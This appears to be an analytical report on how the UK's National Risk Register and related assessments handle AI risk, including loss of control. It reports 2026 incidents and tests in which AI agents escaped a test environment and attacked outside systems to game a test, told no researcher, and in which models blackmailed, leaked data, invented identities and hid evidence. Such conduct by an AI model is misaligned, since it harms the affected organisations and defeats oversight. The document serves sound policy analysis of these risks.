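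The official definition is looser than the word "chronic" suggests. Both the 2023 and the 2025 editions say that chronic risks "generally, but not always" develop over a longer period. The test is therefore whether a harm would need an emergency response, not how fast it develops, and some AI harms would need one. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". His statement is hard to reconcile with a category for gradual erosion.

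Officials can treat a problem as both chronic and acute. They often analyse the continuing problem in the CRA and score its sudden forms in the register. The table compares the CRA's list with entries in the register's 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Chronic risk | Acute entries for its sudden forms |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Heatwaves, flooding, drought, wildfire |
| Changes in the nature of terrorism | Several kinds of terrorist attack |
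| Animal diseases | Outbreaks of four named diseases |
| Reliance on digital platforms | Digital resilience failure, added in 2026 |
| Antimicrobial resistance | None of its own; it can worsen pandemics and other outbreaks |
| Artificial intelligence | None of its own; it can worsen cyber and biological attacks |

Officials class AI as a chronic risk, as they do antimicrobial resistance. The register gives the example of a pandemic in which antibiotics no longer work, so more patients die of secondary bacterial infections. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA)'s *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) applies techniques from the NSRA to health threats over the next five years, and describes resistance as a "key driver" of how several of those threats would affect the country. Resistance already had a five-year national action plan when the 2023 register came out. The CRA's AI entry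 lists institutions and a plan for AI's economic opportunities, but no equivalent plan for reducing its risks.

The comparison works as long as AI only makes other emergencies worse. Resistant bacteria cause infections that doctors already recognise and know how to manage. An AI system acting outside human control could require a different response. Officials would have to find out which system was responsible, where it was running and who could stop it, and they might depend on the company that built it for all three answers. A plan for a criminal cyber attack would cover some of this work, but it would assume a human attacker whom the police could identify or deter.

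Climate change is the better model for that kind of case. Officials score particular floods and heatwaves because climate change as a whole is too broad for one scenario, and so is artificial intelligence. They could likewise keep AI in the CRA and add an acute entry for one specific accident, with its own scenario and lead department.

The climate example also shows how officials might resist adding an AI accident to the register. In 2025, Jarvis answered a question about climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which gradual change becomes abrupt or irreversible. He wrote that the register focuses on events in the next two to five years. That reasoning would justify leaving out an AI accident only if officials believed that one could not plausibly happen within five years, and Narayan's answer suggests that the government is less sure than that.

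## AI as an amplifier of cyber, biological and disinformation risks

The register has no entry for an emergency caused by AI itself, but officials treat AI as an amplifier, a factor that makes other listed risks more likely or more harmful. The owner of a risk keeps the existing scenario, such as malware in a water company's control systems, and considers whether AI justifies a higher score for likelihood or impact. In the CRA, the UK Government describes the same two effects for chronic risks in general. Officials have published much more about the direction of AI's effect than about its size, which the scores depend on.

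### The new entries of 2026

Five of the entries officials added in July 2026 concern computer systems. The table gives the likelihood of the three attacks over two years and of the other two risks over five years.

| New entry | Impact | Likelihood | Reason in the government's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Moderate | 5–25% | Reliance on vulnerable technology |
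| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Moderate | 5–25% | Reported attacks on the water sector |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Moderate | 5–25% | None |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | Significant | 5–25% | Reliance on vulnerable technology |
| Digital resilience failure | Significant | 5–25% | Global IT outage of July 2024 |

Infosecurity Magazine describes the scenarios. In the data infrastructure attack, a sophisticated attacker steals information from at least one colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their servers. Recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. In the water scenario, malware leaves a company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery could take several months. An attack on police systems would compromise investigations and put staff at risk.

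A digital resilience failure is a general collapse of IT that stops communications, border control and financial systems. Assessors rate its likelihood from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. Its point on the matrix is in the middle of both ranges.

Ministers announced seven new risks, but their documents list eight between them. The UK Government guide lists seven: the water attack, the two data infrastructure risks, digital resilience failure, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The Cabinet Office press release also counts seven but includes the attack on police systems, which the guide omits.

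The totals support the official figure of seven new risks. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from a professional body for business continuity, reports 95 risks in the register, up from 89 in 2025. Officials announced one removal, disruption to Russian gas supplies, so seven additions would bring the total to 95. The eighth name is therefore probably a revised version of an older entry, unless officials dropped a second risk without announcing it.

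AI features more prominently in the press release than in the guide's explanations of the new risks, and officials would probably have added most of them without it. According to the press release, officials added the three cyber attacks "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". The guide puts the data infrastructure risks and digital resilience failure under a heading about technology and AI, but attributes them to the country's reliance on vulnerable systems. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, caused the July 2024 outage. The guide doesn't mention AI in connection with democracy, criminal justice or gas.

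### How the bands can hide a large change

If AI multiplies the two-year likelihood of an attack by 2.25, a risk that started at 4 per cent rises to 9 per cent and moves up a band. A risk that started at 6 per cent rises to 13.5 per cent and stays in the same band. Only the first looks worse on the matrix, even though the second has grown more, by 7.5 percentage points compared with 5.

Most of the bands span a factor of five, so AI would have to make a risk five times as likely to guarantee a higher score. For a smaller multiplier *m*, the chance of crossing into the next band is log *m* ÷ log 5, if the risk is equally likely to start anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale. Doubling a risk's likelihood would therefore have a 43 per cent chance of raising its score, and multiplying it by 2.25 would have a chance of about 50 per cent.

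The impact scale has the same problem. Each cost band is ten times the one below, so an attack could become several times as expensive without changing its economic score. Officials may have finer estimates, but readers comparing two editions of the register see only the bands.

### Cyber attacks

AI can increase both an attacker's capability and a target's vulnerability. Much of the official evidence comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

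In January 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years, and expected the ransomware threat to grow. In a later assessment covering the period to 2027, it judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of states and other groups to break into systems. It also judged that organisations are almost certainly giving attackers more targets by building AI into their own technology, particularly in critical infrastructure.

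"Almost certainly" is the strongest phrase on the intelligence yardstick. It expresses confidence that the effect is real, but the forecast would be correct whether the increase was 10 per cent or tenfold. A risk owner needs to know roughly how large the increase will be to choose a score.

NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned of AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028 at the launch of the 2026 annual review, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The NCSC expects attackers to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across the country's infrastructure, as RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* explains.

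Horne's forecast and the register could both be right, even though the register gives the new attacks a likelihood of only 5–25 per cent over roughly the same two years. Horne was talking about any AI attack on any part of the infrastructure, while each score in the register is for one severe scenario.

British officials differ on whether AI changes what attackers do. Jones told Parliament that AI offers criminals "new ways" to carry out attacks. According to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026), Horne said in his speech that AI lets people find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses much faster and in much greater numbers, but has not created new kinds of attack.

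If Horne is right, the existing scenarios are still usable and only their scores need revising. In its review, the NCSC expects attackers to use AI mostly to scale up familiar techniques and less to find new vulnerabilities, which supports his view. That expectation may already be too cautious, since Boston 25 News also reports that governments and companies had spent the previous week fixing two critical flaws that AI had helped to discover in a programming language vital to 70 per cent of the world's websites.

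AI may increase the threat to infrastructure more by speeding up attacks than by making hacking accessible to more people. Horne attributes three quarters of attacks on infrastructure to hostile states, which had skilled hackers long before they had AI. Britain and EU governments blame Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without electricity. Such attackers gain less from AI's help with the basics than from being able to work on many targets at once.

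The register's scenario for an attack on water infrastructure involves a single company. Assessors rate it moderate, but they rate an accidental failure of water infrastructure catastrophic. If AI let an attacker disable several water companies at once, the result could resemble the accidental failure. Raising the likelihood of the single-company attack would not capture this, so the scenario's owner would have to write a larger one.

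The register's scores may not reflect a rise in smaller attacks, because a likelihood score measures only the chance that a scenario happens at least once. Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the number of cyber incidents. One attack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million in direct losses, which falls in the register's band of hundreds of millions of pounds. The NCSC puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at almost $20 billion a year, which would reach the top economic level if a single event caused it. If AI doubled the number of medium-sized attacks, the country could lose billions of pounds more each year without any change in the scores.

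Vulnerability depends on how organisations use AI themselves, as well as on how attackers use it. Cynthia Overby of the software company Rocket Software told Professional Security that almost half of employees use AI tools that their employer has not approved, and that a third have shared company research or datasets with them. Her figures need some caution because she works for a vendor.

### Biological attacks

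The CRA's note on AI and biological weapons mentions only AI's help with design, which is one stage of an attack. The attacker must also obtain materials, produce the agent in a laboratory and release it effectively. AI can raise the chance of success at any stage only to the extent that the stage would be an obstacle without it.

In an invented example, an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of success at design, 10 per cent at production and 50 per cent at release, so the chance of completing all three is 1 per cent. An AI system that raised the chance at design to 80 per cent would raise the overall chance to 4 per cent. But if the attacker already had an 80 per cent chance at design, even perfect advice on design would raise the overall chance only from 4 to 5 per cent. The owner of the risk therefore needs to know which stage stops most attackers. A model's ability to answer difficult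 questions about biology is little evidence of how much it would help with production, which depends on practical skill.

The intelligence yardstick is particularly unhelpful here. If AI tripled the chance of an attack from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, an analyst could still call it a "remote chance", even though the change would add 200 expected deaths for an attack that would kill 100,000 people.

A contagious agent also fits more than one of the register's categories. Releasing one would cause an emergency like the one in the pandemic entry, but the CRA's diagram links AI to CBRN attacks and not to pandemics. Even if the owner of the pandemic risk took AI into account, an extra 0.2 percentage points would not be noticeable in such a wide band.

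Hospitals need tests, vaccines and protective equipment whether a pathogen is natural or designed with AI, so the response to an outbreak depends little on how much AI adds to the risk. According to Defence Online, the government has committed around £1 billion to health protection measures under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres. It has also started a new biosurveillance programme to monitor for biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office progress report. These measures would be useful whatever AI's effect, but officials working on prevention need an estimate of that effect to decide how strictly to limit what AI systems tell users about pathogens.

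### Disinformation and elections

The new entry on interference in democracy covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material, deterioration of the online information space, and foreign involvement in any of these. AI could contribute to all of them, but officials discuss its role elsewhere. In a section on longer-term challenges, the Cabinet Office progress report warns that highly realistic deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio) are spreading false news faster than ever and could reduce trust in public institutions. The guide to the register mentions disinformation as a tactic of hostile states, without referring to AI.

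Timing may explain part of the gap, because officials published the CRA's links between AI and acute risks a year before the democracy entry existed. The entry also fits the acute category poorly, because online information spaces usually deteriorate gradually and officials describe chronic risks as gradual.

The House of Lords Library (2026) covered disinformation, foreign interference and public trust in a single briefing for a Lords debate scheduled for 25 June 2026, less than three weeks before the new register came out. The three are closely connected in politics, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate. If trust in elections fell, an assessor would struggle to say how much of the fall came from AI-made falsehoods rather than older kinds of propaganda or ordinary dissatisfaction with government.

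Scoring the risk of AI disinformation takes more than proof that AI can persuade people. A campaign that reached one million of 30 million voters and changed the votes of 2 per cent of those it reached would move 20,000 votes, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Spread evenly over the UK's 650 constituencies, that is about 31 votes in each, which would rarely change a result, but the same votes concentrated in ten closely fought constituencies would be 2,000 in each, enough to change some results. AI might make each message more convincing, deliver it to more people or help the campaign choose its targets. An experiment that measures how far a message shifts opinion tests only the first of these.

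Interference can also do harm without changing any votes, if enough people come to believe that the result was false. The register's impact scale could capture this damage under its dimensions for public behaviour and security, but both are harder to measure than deaths or costs. The guide doesn't list interference in democracy among the most significant risks.

### One cause behind many risks

Treating AI as an amplifier has practical advantages because each risk on the register already has a lead department and a planning scenario. Officials can improve water companies' defences without first agreeing on how capable AI will become. In its 2023 paper on generative AI, the government expected the technology mainly to amplify existing risks up to 2025, and Horne's account of cyber attacks in 2026 is consistent with that.

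But because no step in the method combines the owners' findings, several small changes can add up to a large one that nobody records. For example, suppose five independent cyber risks each have a 6 per cent chance of happening over two years. The chance that at least one happens is 27 per cent, and the chance that two or more happen is 3 per cent. If AI multiplies each risk's likelihood by 2.25, these figures rise to 52 and 14 per cent. All five risks stay in the 5–25 per cent band, so the matrix does not change.

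Real attacks would not be independent. If water companies, data centres and police forces used software with the same flaw, attackers with the same AI tool could exploit it in all three at about the same time, and the affected organisations would compete for the same specialists. The guide advises organisations to consider how their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed together. Officials could apply the same reasoning to AI by giving every risk owner the same assumptions about what AI systems will be able to do in two years, then adding up the effects.

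A business that wants to know what the government thinks about AI has to piece the answer together from different entries and documents. Many won't, given that BCI found that just over 40 per cent of organisations use national or industry risk registers to look for emerging threats. The practitioners BCI surveyed also regard AI as a major concern in its own right over the next five to ten years, alongside cyber security and climate risks.

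An owner can raise a score only for a scenario that already exists. The register's cyber attack scenarios all assume a human or state attacker. Digital resilience failure needs no attacker, but it covers systems that stop working, and an AI system that escaped human control might still work well. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis replied that officials keep all the register's risks under review. The edition that followed in July added no such scenario.

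## Loss of control over AI in official assessments

The British government assesses the risk of losing control over AI in a register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but it has disclosed very little about the register. In his answer to an MP on 25 February 2026, Jarvis neither promised to add loss-of-control scenarios to the NRR nor ruled it out.

### What is public about the department's register

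Jarvis wrote that the register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" to the UK, across national security, defence, the economy and society. He described no scenarios and gave no scores, assessment period or owners. An outsider therefore can't tell whether officials mean a brief incident that engineers stop or a permanent loss of control, or whether they use the same scales as the NSRA.

According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to work with AISI on reducing the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. Under the government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, departments should keep a central log of AI risks and share it with this team, which coordinates the work. Staff should think of as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem", whereas the NRR leaves out highly unlikely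 extremes. The toolkit seems meant for departments that use AI themselves, so the logs are probably a better source on problems such as faulty benefits software than on frontier models at American companies.

MPs put several related questions to DSIT on 20 February, while campaign groups were pressing Parliament on the subject. One was about what mechanisms coordinate preparedness for loss of control across government. Narayan answered on 5 March that AISI studies the capabilities that could help AI evade human control, and that the Alignment Project distributes up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow their operators' goals. Such research may make an emergency less likely, but he named no body that would coordinate the response to one.

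Asked how AISI receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure, Narayan replied that it works with leading developers to measure what advanced models can do. Those measurements help officials anticipate what a new model might do, but they are a poor way to learn that an AI system has misbehaved at a power company.

### The 2023 papers and the International AI Safety Report

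In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The office did not know how quickly AI systems might gain the ability to undermine human control, or whether they would use it. It expected the harm to depend on a system's objectives and on what it could access. Some experts thought an AI system with control over weapons or financial systems could threaten human survival, whether people had granted that control or the system had taken it. Many experts thought this very unlikely, but the office concluded that it had too little evidence to rule it out.

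The discussion paper *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* described two ways humans could lose control of AI. People might hand over more and more decisions because of commercial or geopolitical pressure, or future systems might try to increase their own influence. Governments at the Bletchley summit then signed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The RAND study for the US government later discussed human disempowerment, and Chinese policy documents use their own terms for loss of control over AI.

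The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because they trust automation too much, or because competitors are automating. In the active form, the system itself undermines control. Someone may have designed it to, or it may be misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended. A developer can cause misalignment without malice by specifying a goal badly.

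The 2026 edition uses "loss of control" only for cases in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reports that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. It notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and that some consider such scenarios implausible.

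Most of this evidence comes from experiments. In one that the Lords Library describes, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company, and some models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. This stress test shows that such behaviour can occur under conditions the researchers chose, but it was not designed to measure how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, which risk assessors also need to know.

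British agencies have moved in the same direction with similar caution. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that his agency had to think about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, but that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". Two months later, the AI Security Institute judged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving. On 29 January 2026 a peer quoted the report's worst case to the House of Lords: "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

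### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, two days after the new NRR appeared, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities.

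More than 1,200 agents left the test environment, coordinated with one another and attacked outside systems, according to the National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages but only about 700 of them joined the attack. No agent alerted a researcher, and OpenAI did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking it.

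The National Law Review says the agents carried out the attack to pass a test they expected to fail, while METR says they were trying to find out how the test was scored. Neither account describes an attempt to escape human control permanently. This is only partly reassuring for an emergency planner, because a hospital that shared the affected systems would lose them whatever the agents' aim.

AISI's own tests in late July produced related behaviour. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that Anthropic's model Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and attempted to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, and AISI said this was the first time that risks from autonomy and deception had emerged so clearly without explicit prompting.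 AISI removes many of the public versions' restrictions in such tests, so the result is weak evidence about products a British company might buy, but stronger evidence about models inside laboratories, where the July attack also began.

TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* lists two similar failures at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Google. It also lists a case in June when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

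Whether any of this was loss of control depends on the definition. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sets out a framework for spotting warning signs. The institute's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as models departing from authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. The July attack arguably met that definition for several days, because OpenAI could not constrain agents that it did not know were attacking anyone. It did not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people could still regain control.

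An assessor would have a recent precedent under the first definition but none under the second. RAND Europe, which the UK government commissioned to study how to prepare for such incidents, recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on a shared definition. In February 2026, an MP asked how DSIT defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan's reply began with models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", which also describes an ordinary software fault.

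Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable told TechRadar that calling the agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". He has a point, since companies chose to run the tests and failed to contain them. But the NRR also covers industrial accidents that may be a company's fault, so corporate responsibility is no reason to leave a scenario out.

### Official reassessment since July

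Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask for the government's view of the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Narayan had by then become Minister for AI, with a post in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and another in the Cabinet Office, which compiles the NRR and could add an entry.

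On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI, the NCSC and the culture and digital department would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The amendments would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. This was a change from seven months earlier, when Narayan had answered a question about preparedness by listing research projects.

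It is uncertain how much the announcement will achieve. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the announcement contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. Her most specific criticism was that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services. Reports from victims would have helped in the July attack, which the victim noticed first. But they would not cover near misses that a developer stopped inside its own laboratory, and officials could learn a good deal from those.

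The most senior reassessment came on 30 November, when AISI published a letter to the Prime Minister. AISI wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It added that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that it had no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

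The letter's argument concerns AI companies that use AI to build their next models. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and errors those systems miss could affect later models. Inc. Russia, a business publication that summarises the letter at length, reports that AISI considers even partial automation dangerous for this reason. This is the passive form of loss of control in the International AI Safety Report, and it can happen without any model plotting against anyone.

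AISI also listed reasons for doubt. Progress could slow if computing power or training data ran short, or because AI has difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were also the developers' own estimates. AISI gave no probability, so a department couldn't turn the letter into a likelihood score, but the letter would make it hard to argue that the scenario was too far-fetched to assess.

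Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that humans must always keep control over AI systems, and announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. When AI first appeared in the NRR in 2023, Darren Jones called for a similar body, a National Security Council sub-committee to track AI risk, Tech Monitor reported. None of the announcements between July and the end of November included an acute-risk entry for loss of control.

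### What an acute entry would need

Entries in the NRR set out a scenario, its assumptions and the response capabilities needed, as CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* noted of the 2023 edition. The table uses that format for a loss-of-control accident. It is an illustration that no official has proposed or reviewed.

| Field | Illustrative text | Can officials fill it in today? |
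|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI agents on test at a foreign developer break into a company that hosts software for British hospitals, councils and payment firms | Yes, by adapting the July attack |
| Assumptions | The developer notices nothing for a week; the agents do not intend to cause harm; some keep running after the first attempt to stop them | Partly; the third assumption is a guess |
| Affected services | Hospital appointments, council payments and card payments fail for up to two weeks | Mostly, by borrowing from existing cyber scenarios |
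| Evidence for likelihood | Disclosed incidents, near misses and AISI's tests | Barely; incidents exist, but no reliable rate |
| Response capability | A named department can reach the developer at any hour, trace the agents and have them shut down | No; officials began work on this in October 2026 |
| Recovery | The host restores its data, and investigators confirm that no agent is still active | Partly; only the first half is routine |

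The trigger was the hardest field to fill before July 2026. It is now among the easiest, but likelihood is still difficult. TechRadar's list includes at least six separate events in 2026. If six occurred each year for five years, the NRR's assessment period for accidents, there would be 30 events. If each had a probability *p* of disrupting British services as badly as in the illustration, the chance of at least one such disruption would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰.

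- If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.3 per cent, and the risk scores 2 out of 5 for likelihood.
- If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 3 per cent, for a score of 3.
- If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance is 26 per cent, for the top score of 5.

Nobody has measured *p*, and there are too few published incidents to choose between these values. The rate of six a year is also doubtful. It may be too low, because developers may not have disclosed every event and are running more agents, or too high, because they have strong reasons to improve their containment. To reflect this uncertainty, a register entry would have to show a likelihood range covering most of the scale.

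Assessors could instead adapt the method they use to assess attacks. AISI already studies what models can do and how prone they are to act against instructions, and that tendency would take the place of an attacker's intention. The assessments would still be uncertain, but officials could use test results instead of waiting for more accidents.

The most serious gap is in response. The NCSC helps victims of cyber attacks, and much of that help would be the same if an AI agent were responsible. Stopping the agent is a different task, because it may be running on a developer's computers in another country. RAND Europe recommended that developers agree procedures in advance for raising the alarm and containing an incident. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants legislation that would let the government demand information from AI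 companies in a crisis, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed making cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems on their hardware, which would give the companies a reason to find and stop those systems.

British powers over an American developer would be limited. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. In September he asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Narayan later secured access again, but a planner could not assume cooperation within hours.

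Ordinary cyber plans don't fully cover recovery from this attack. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but someone must also decide when it is safe to reconnect. Investigators would have to look for anything left behind, as they do after a criminal attack, and also establish whether any agent was still running elsewhere. They might be unable to do that without the developer's logs.

### Whether the register should have one

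One argument against an entry is that each new risk takes up the time of officials and of local planners, who already have dozens of others to deal with. A Local Resilience Forum in Norfolk can prepare for a sea surge but can do little about an AI laboratory in California. If officials built the scenario from guesses, planners might also train for the wrong event, as they did before Covid-19. The register already covers most of the consequences that local services would face, such as failed hospital computers.

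The argument for adding loss of control to the NSRA is that departments must plan for the risks it lists, and a risk without an owner can be neglected for years. In March, Narayan could not or would not name a coordinating mechanism, which is good evidence that this risk had been neglected. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also argues, citing Covid-19, that governments should prepare for unlikely events if the impact would be high enough. The October plans weaken the claim that nobody is preparing, but they involve cyber and AI specialists, and the hospitals and councils in the illustration would learn little from them.

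The objection that the risk is speculative is much weaker for a temporary loss of control now that AI agents have attacked outside organisations without their developer's knowledge, but it still applies to a permanent one. Permanent loss of control is also a poor fit for the NRR because an emergency plan would be of little use if people could not regain control. The useful work would be prevention, which belongs with AISI, DSIT's register and the new Cabinet committee.

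The evidence of 2026 seems to justify an entry for temporary loss of control, provided that officials publish the wide range of likelihood and don't present the scenario as the worst that AI could do. The entry's owner would have to find out whom to call at each developer and who can order a shutdown. That information would also help in the early hours of a worse incident, when nobody could yet know whether control would return.

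## Assessment periods and the speed of AI progress

If an AI model broke into a hospital's computers during a temporary loss of control, there would be no attacker behind it, so officials would presumably treat the incident as an accident and estimate its likelihood over five years. If a criminal used the same model to break into the same hospital, officials would estimate the likelihood over two years. Using the longer period multiplies the likelihood by about 2.5 if the risk stays constant from year to year, and by about 10 if it doubles every year.

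### The periods in use

| Assessment | Period | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| NRR, malicious risks | 2 years | August 2023, January 2025, July 2026 |
| NRR, non-malicious risks | 5 years | As above |
| UK Health Security Risk Assessment | 5 years | 2025 edition, published June 2026 |
| CRA exercises | 1 to 20 years | July 2025 |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 30 years | Resulting study, October 2024 |

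The UK Government guide to the 2026 register says officials assess malicious risks over two years because such threats "can change much more quickly". Officials used to assess accidents and natural hazards over two years too. The Cabinet Office extended the period for those risks to five years in the assessment behind the 2023 edition, saying officials could judge them "with confidence" further ahead.

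Both decisions depend on how far ahead an assessor can see, and by that test an AI accident is in the wrong group. It has no attacker, but its likelihood depends on a technology that changes at least as fast as most attackers do. A consistent assessor would therefore use a two-year period. But a period that short leaves out most of the growth in a rising risk, and that growth is what a planner would most want to know about AI accidents.

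The two periods also complicate comparisons on the matrix. The Cabinet Office says officials use one scale for both kinds of risk to allow "like-for-like comparison". An attack with a 4 per cent chance of happening over two years would score 3 for likelihood. At the same rate, its chance over five years would be 9.7 per cent (1 − 0.96^2.5), which would score 4 even though the danger is the same.

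Peers raised the problem of short assessment periods before AI appeared in the register. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quoted a criticism that the NSRA neglected risks "which emerge over a longer timeframe". The astronomer Martin Rees, who had served on a Lords committee on extreme risks, told the chamber in January 2023 that two-year likelihoods were not enough when threats might be rising every year. "We need to plan maybe 20 years ahead," he said (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

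By then officials had moved to a five-year assessment period for accidents in the classified assessment. But they still assess massive cyber attacks, one of Rees's examples of a rising threat, over two years. In another exchange that day, recorded in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister Lucy Neville-Rolfe accepted that the main focus was the next five years.

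The government dealt with the longer term separately. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* reported that in 2021 the government was setting up a unit to scan for emerging technologies but had no plans to use its findings in the NSRA. In March 2022, the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* promised a study of how long-term trends, including the use of digital technology, might change the risks in the NSRA or create new ones. The CRA now does much of this work. It looks 20 years ahead "and beyond", so AI is assessed over a longer period than the cyber entries but, unlike them, is not scored.

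The right assessment period depends partly on how long preparation takes. If a department needs three years to train people and sign agreements with AI developers, a two-year likelihood covers only emergencies that would occur before the department is ready.

### How old an edition gets

The assessment period is the span of future time that a risk score covers. The interval between editions determines how old the score is when somebody reads it. Officials can change one without changing the other.

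The 2023 edition came about three years after the 2020 edition, according to a statement by Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, quoted in IEMA's *National Risk Register highlights climate and biodiversity crisis as key threats* (2023). The next two editions each followed after about 18 months. Officials finished the assessment behind the 2023 edition in autumn 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, and published the register in August 2023. If its two-year likelihoods ran from the date of the assessment, they expired in autumn 2024, a few months before the replacement came out on 16 January 2025.

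The first CRA could be four years old before the government replaces it. In its foreword, Pat McFadden, then the responsible minister, wrote that the risks were evolving "every hour, every day", and that the government therefore planned a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which can last until the summer of 2029. The UK Government calls the document a "snapshot in time" and does not promise regular updates across all the risks. That is reasonable for demographic change, where a four-year-old analysis is still mostly right, but the AI entry was already dated when it was published.

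### Doublings between two editions

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly software work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released a few weeks after the 2025 register. By May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon doubled at least four times between these two models, which both came out between one edition of the register and the next.

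The number of doublings in a given interval depends heavily on the estimate of the trend. The table shows the number under three estimates, for the 544 days between the 2025 and 2026 registers and for a four-year gap between editions of the CRA.

| Estimated doubling time | Between the two registers | Growth in task length | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, trend since 2024) | 6.1 doublings | 69 times | 16.4 doublings |
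| 4.2 months (AISI, for tasks completed 80% of the time) | 4.3 doublings | 19 times | 11.4 doublings |
| 196 days (METR, trend since 2019) | 2.8 doublings | 7 times | 7.4 doublings |

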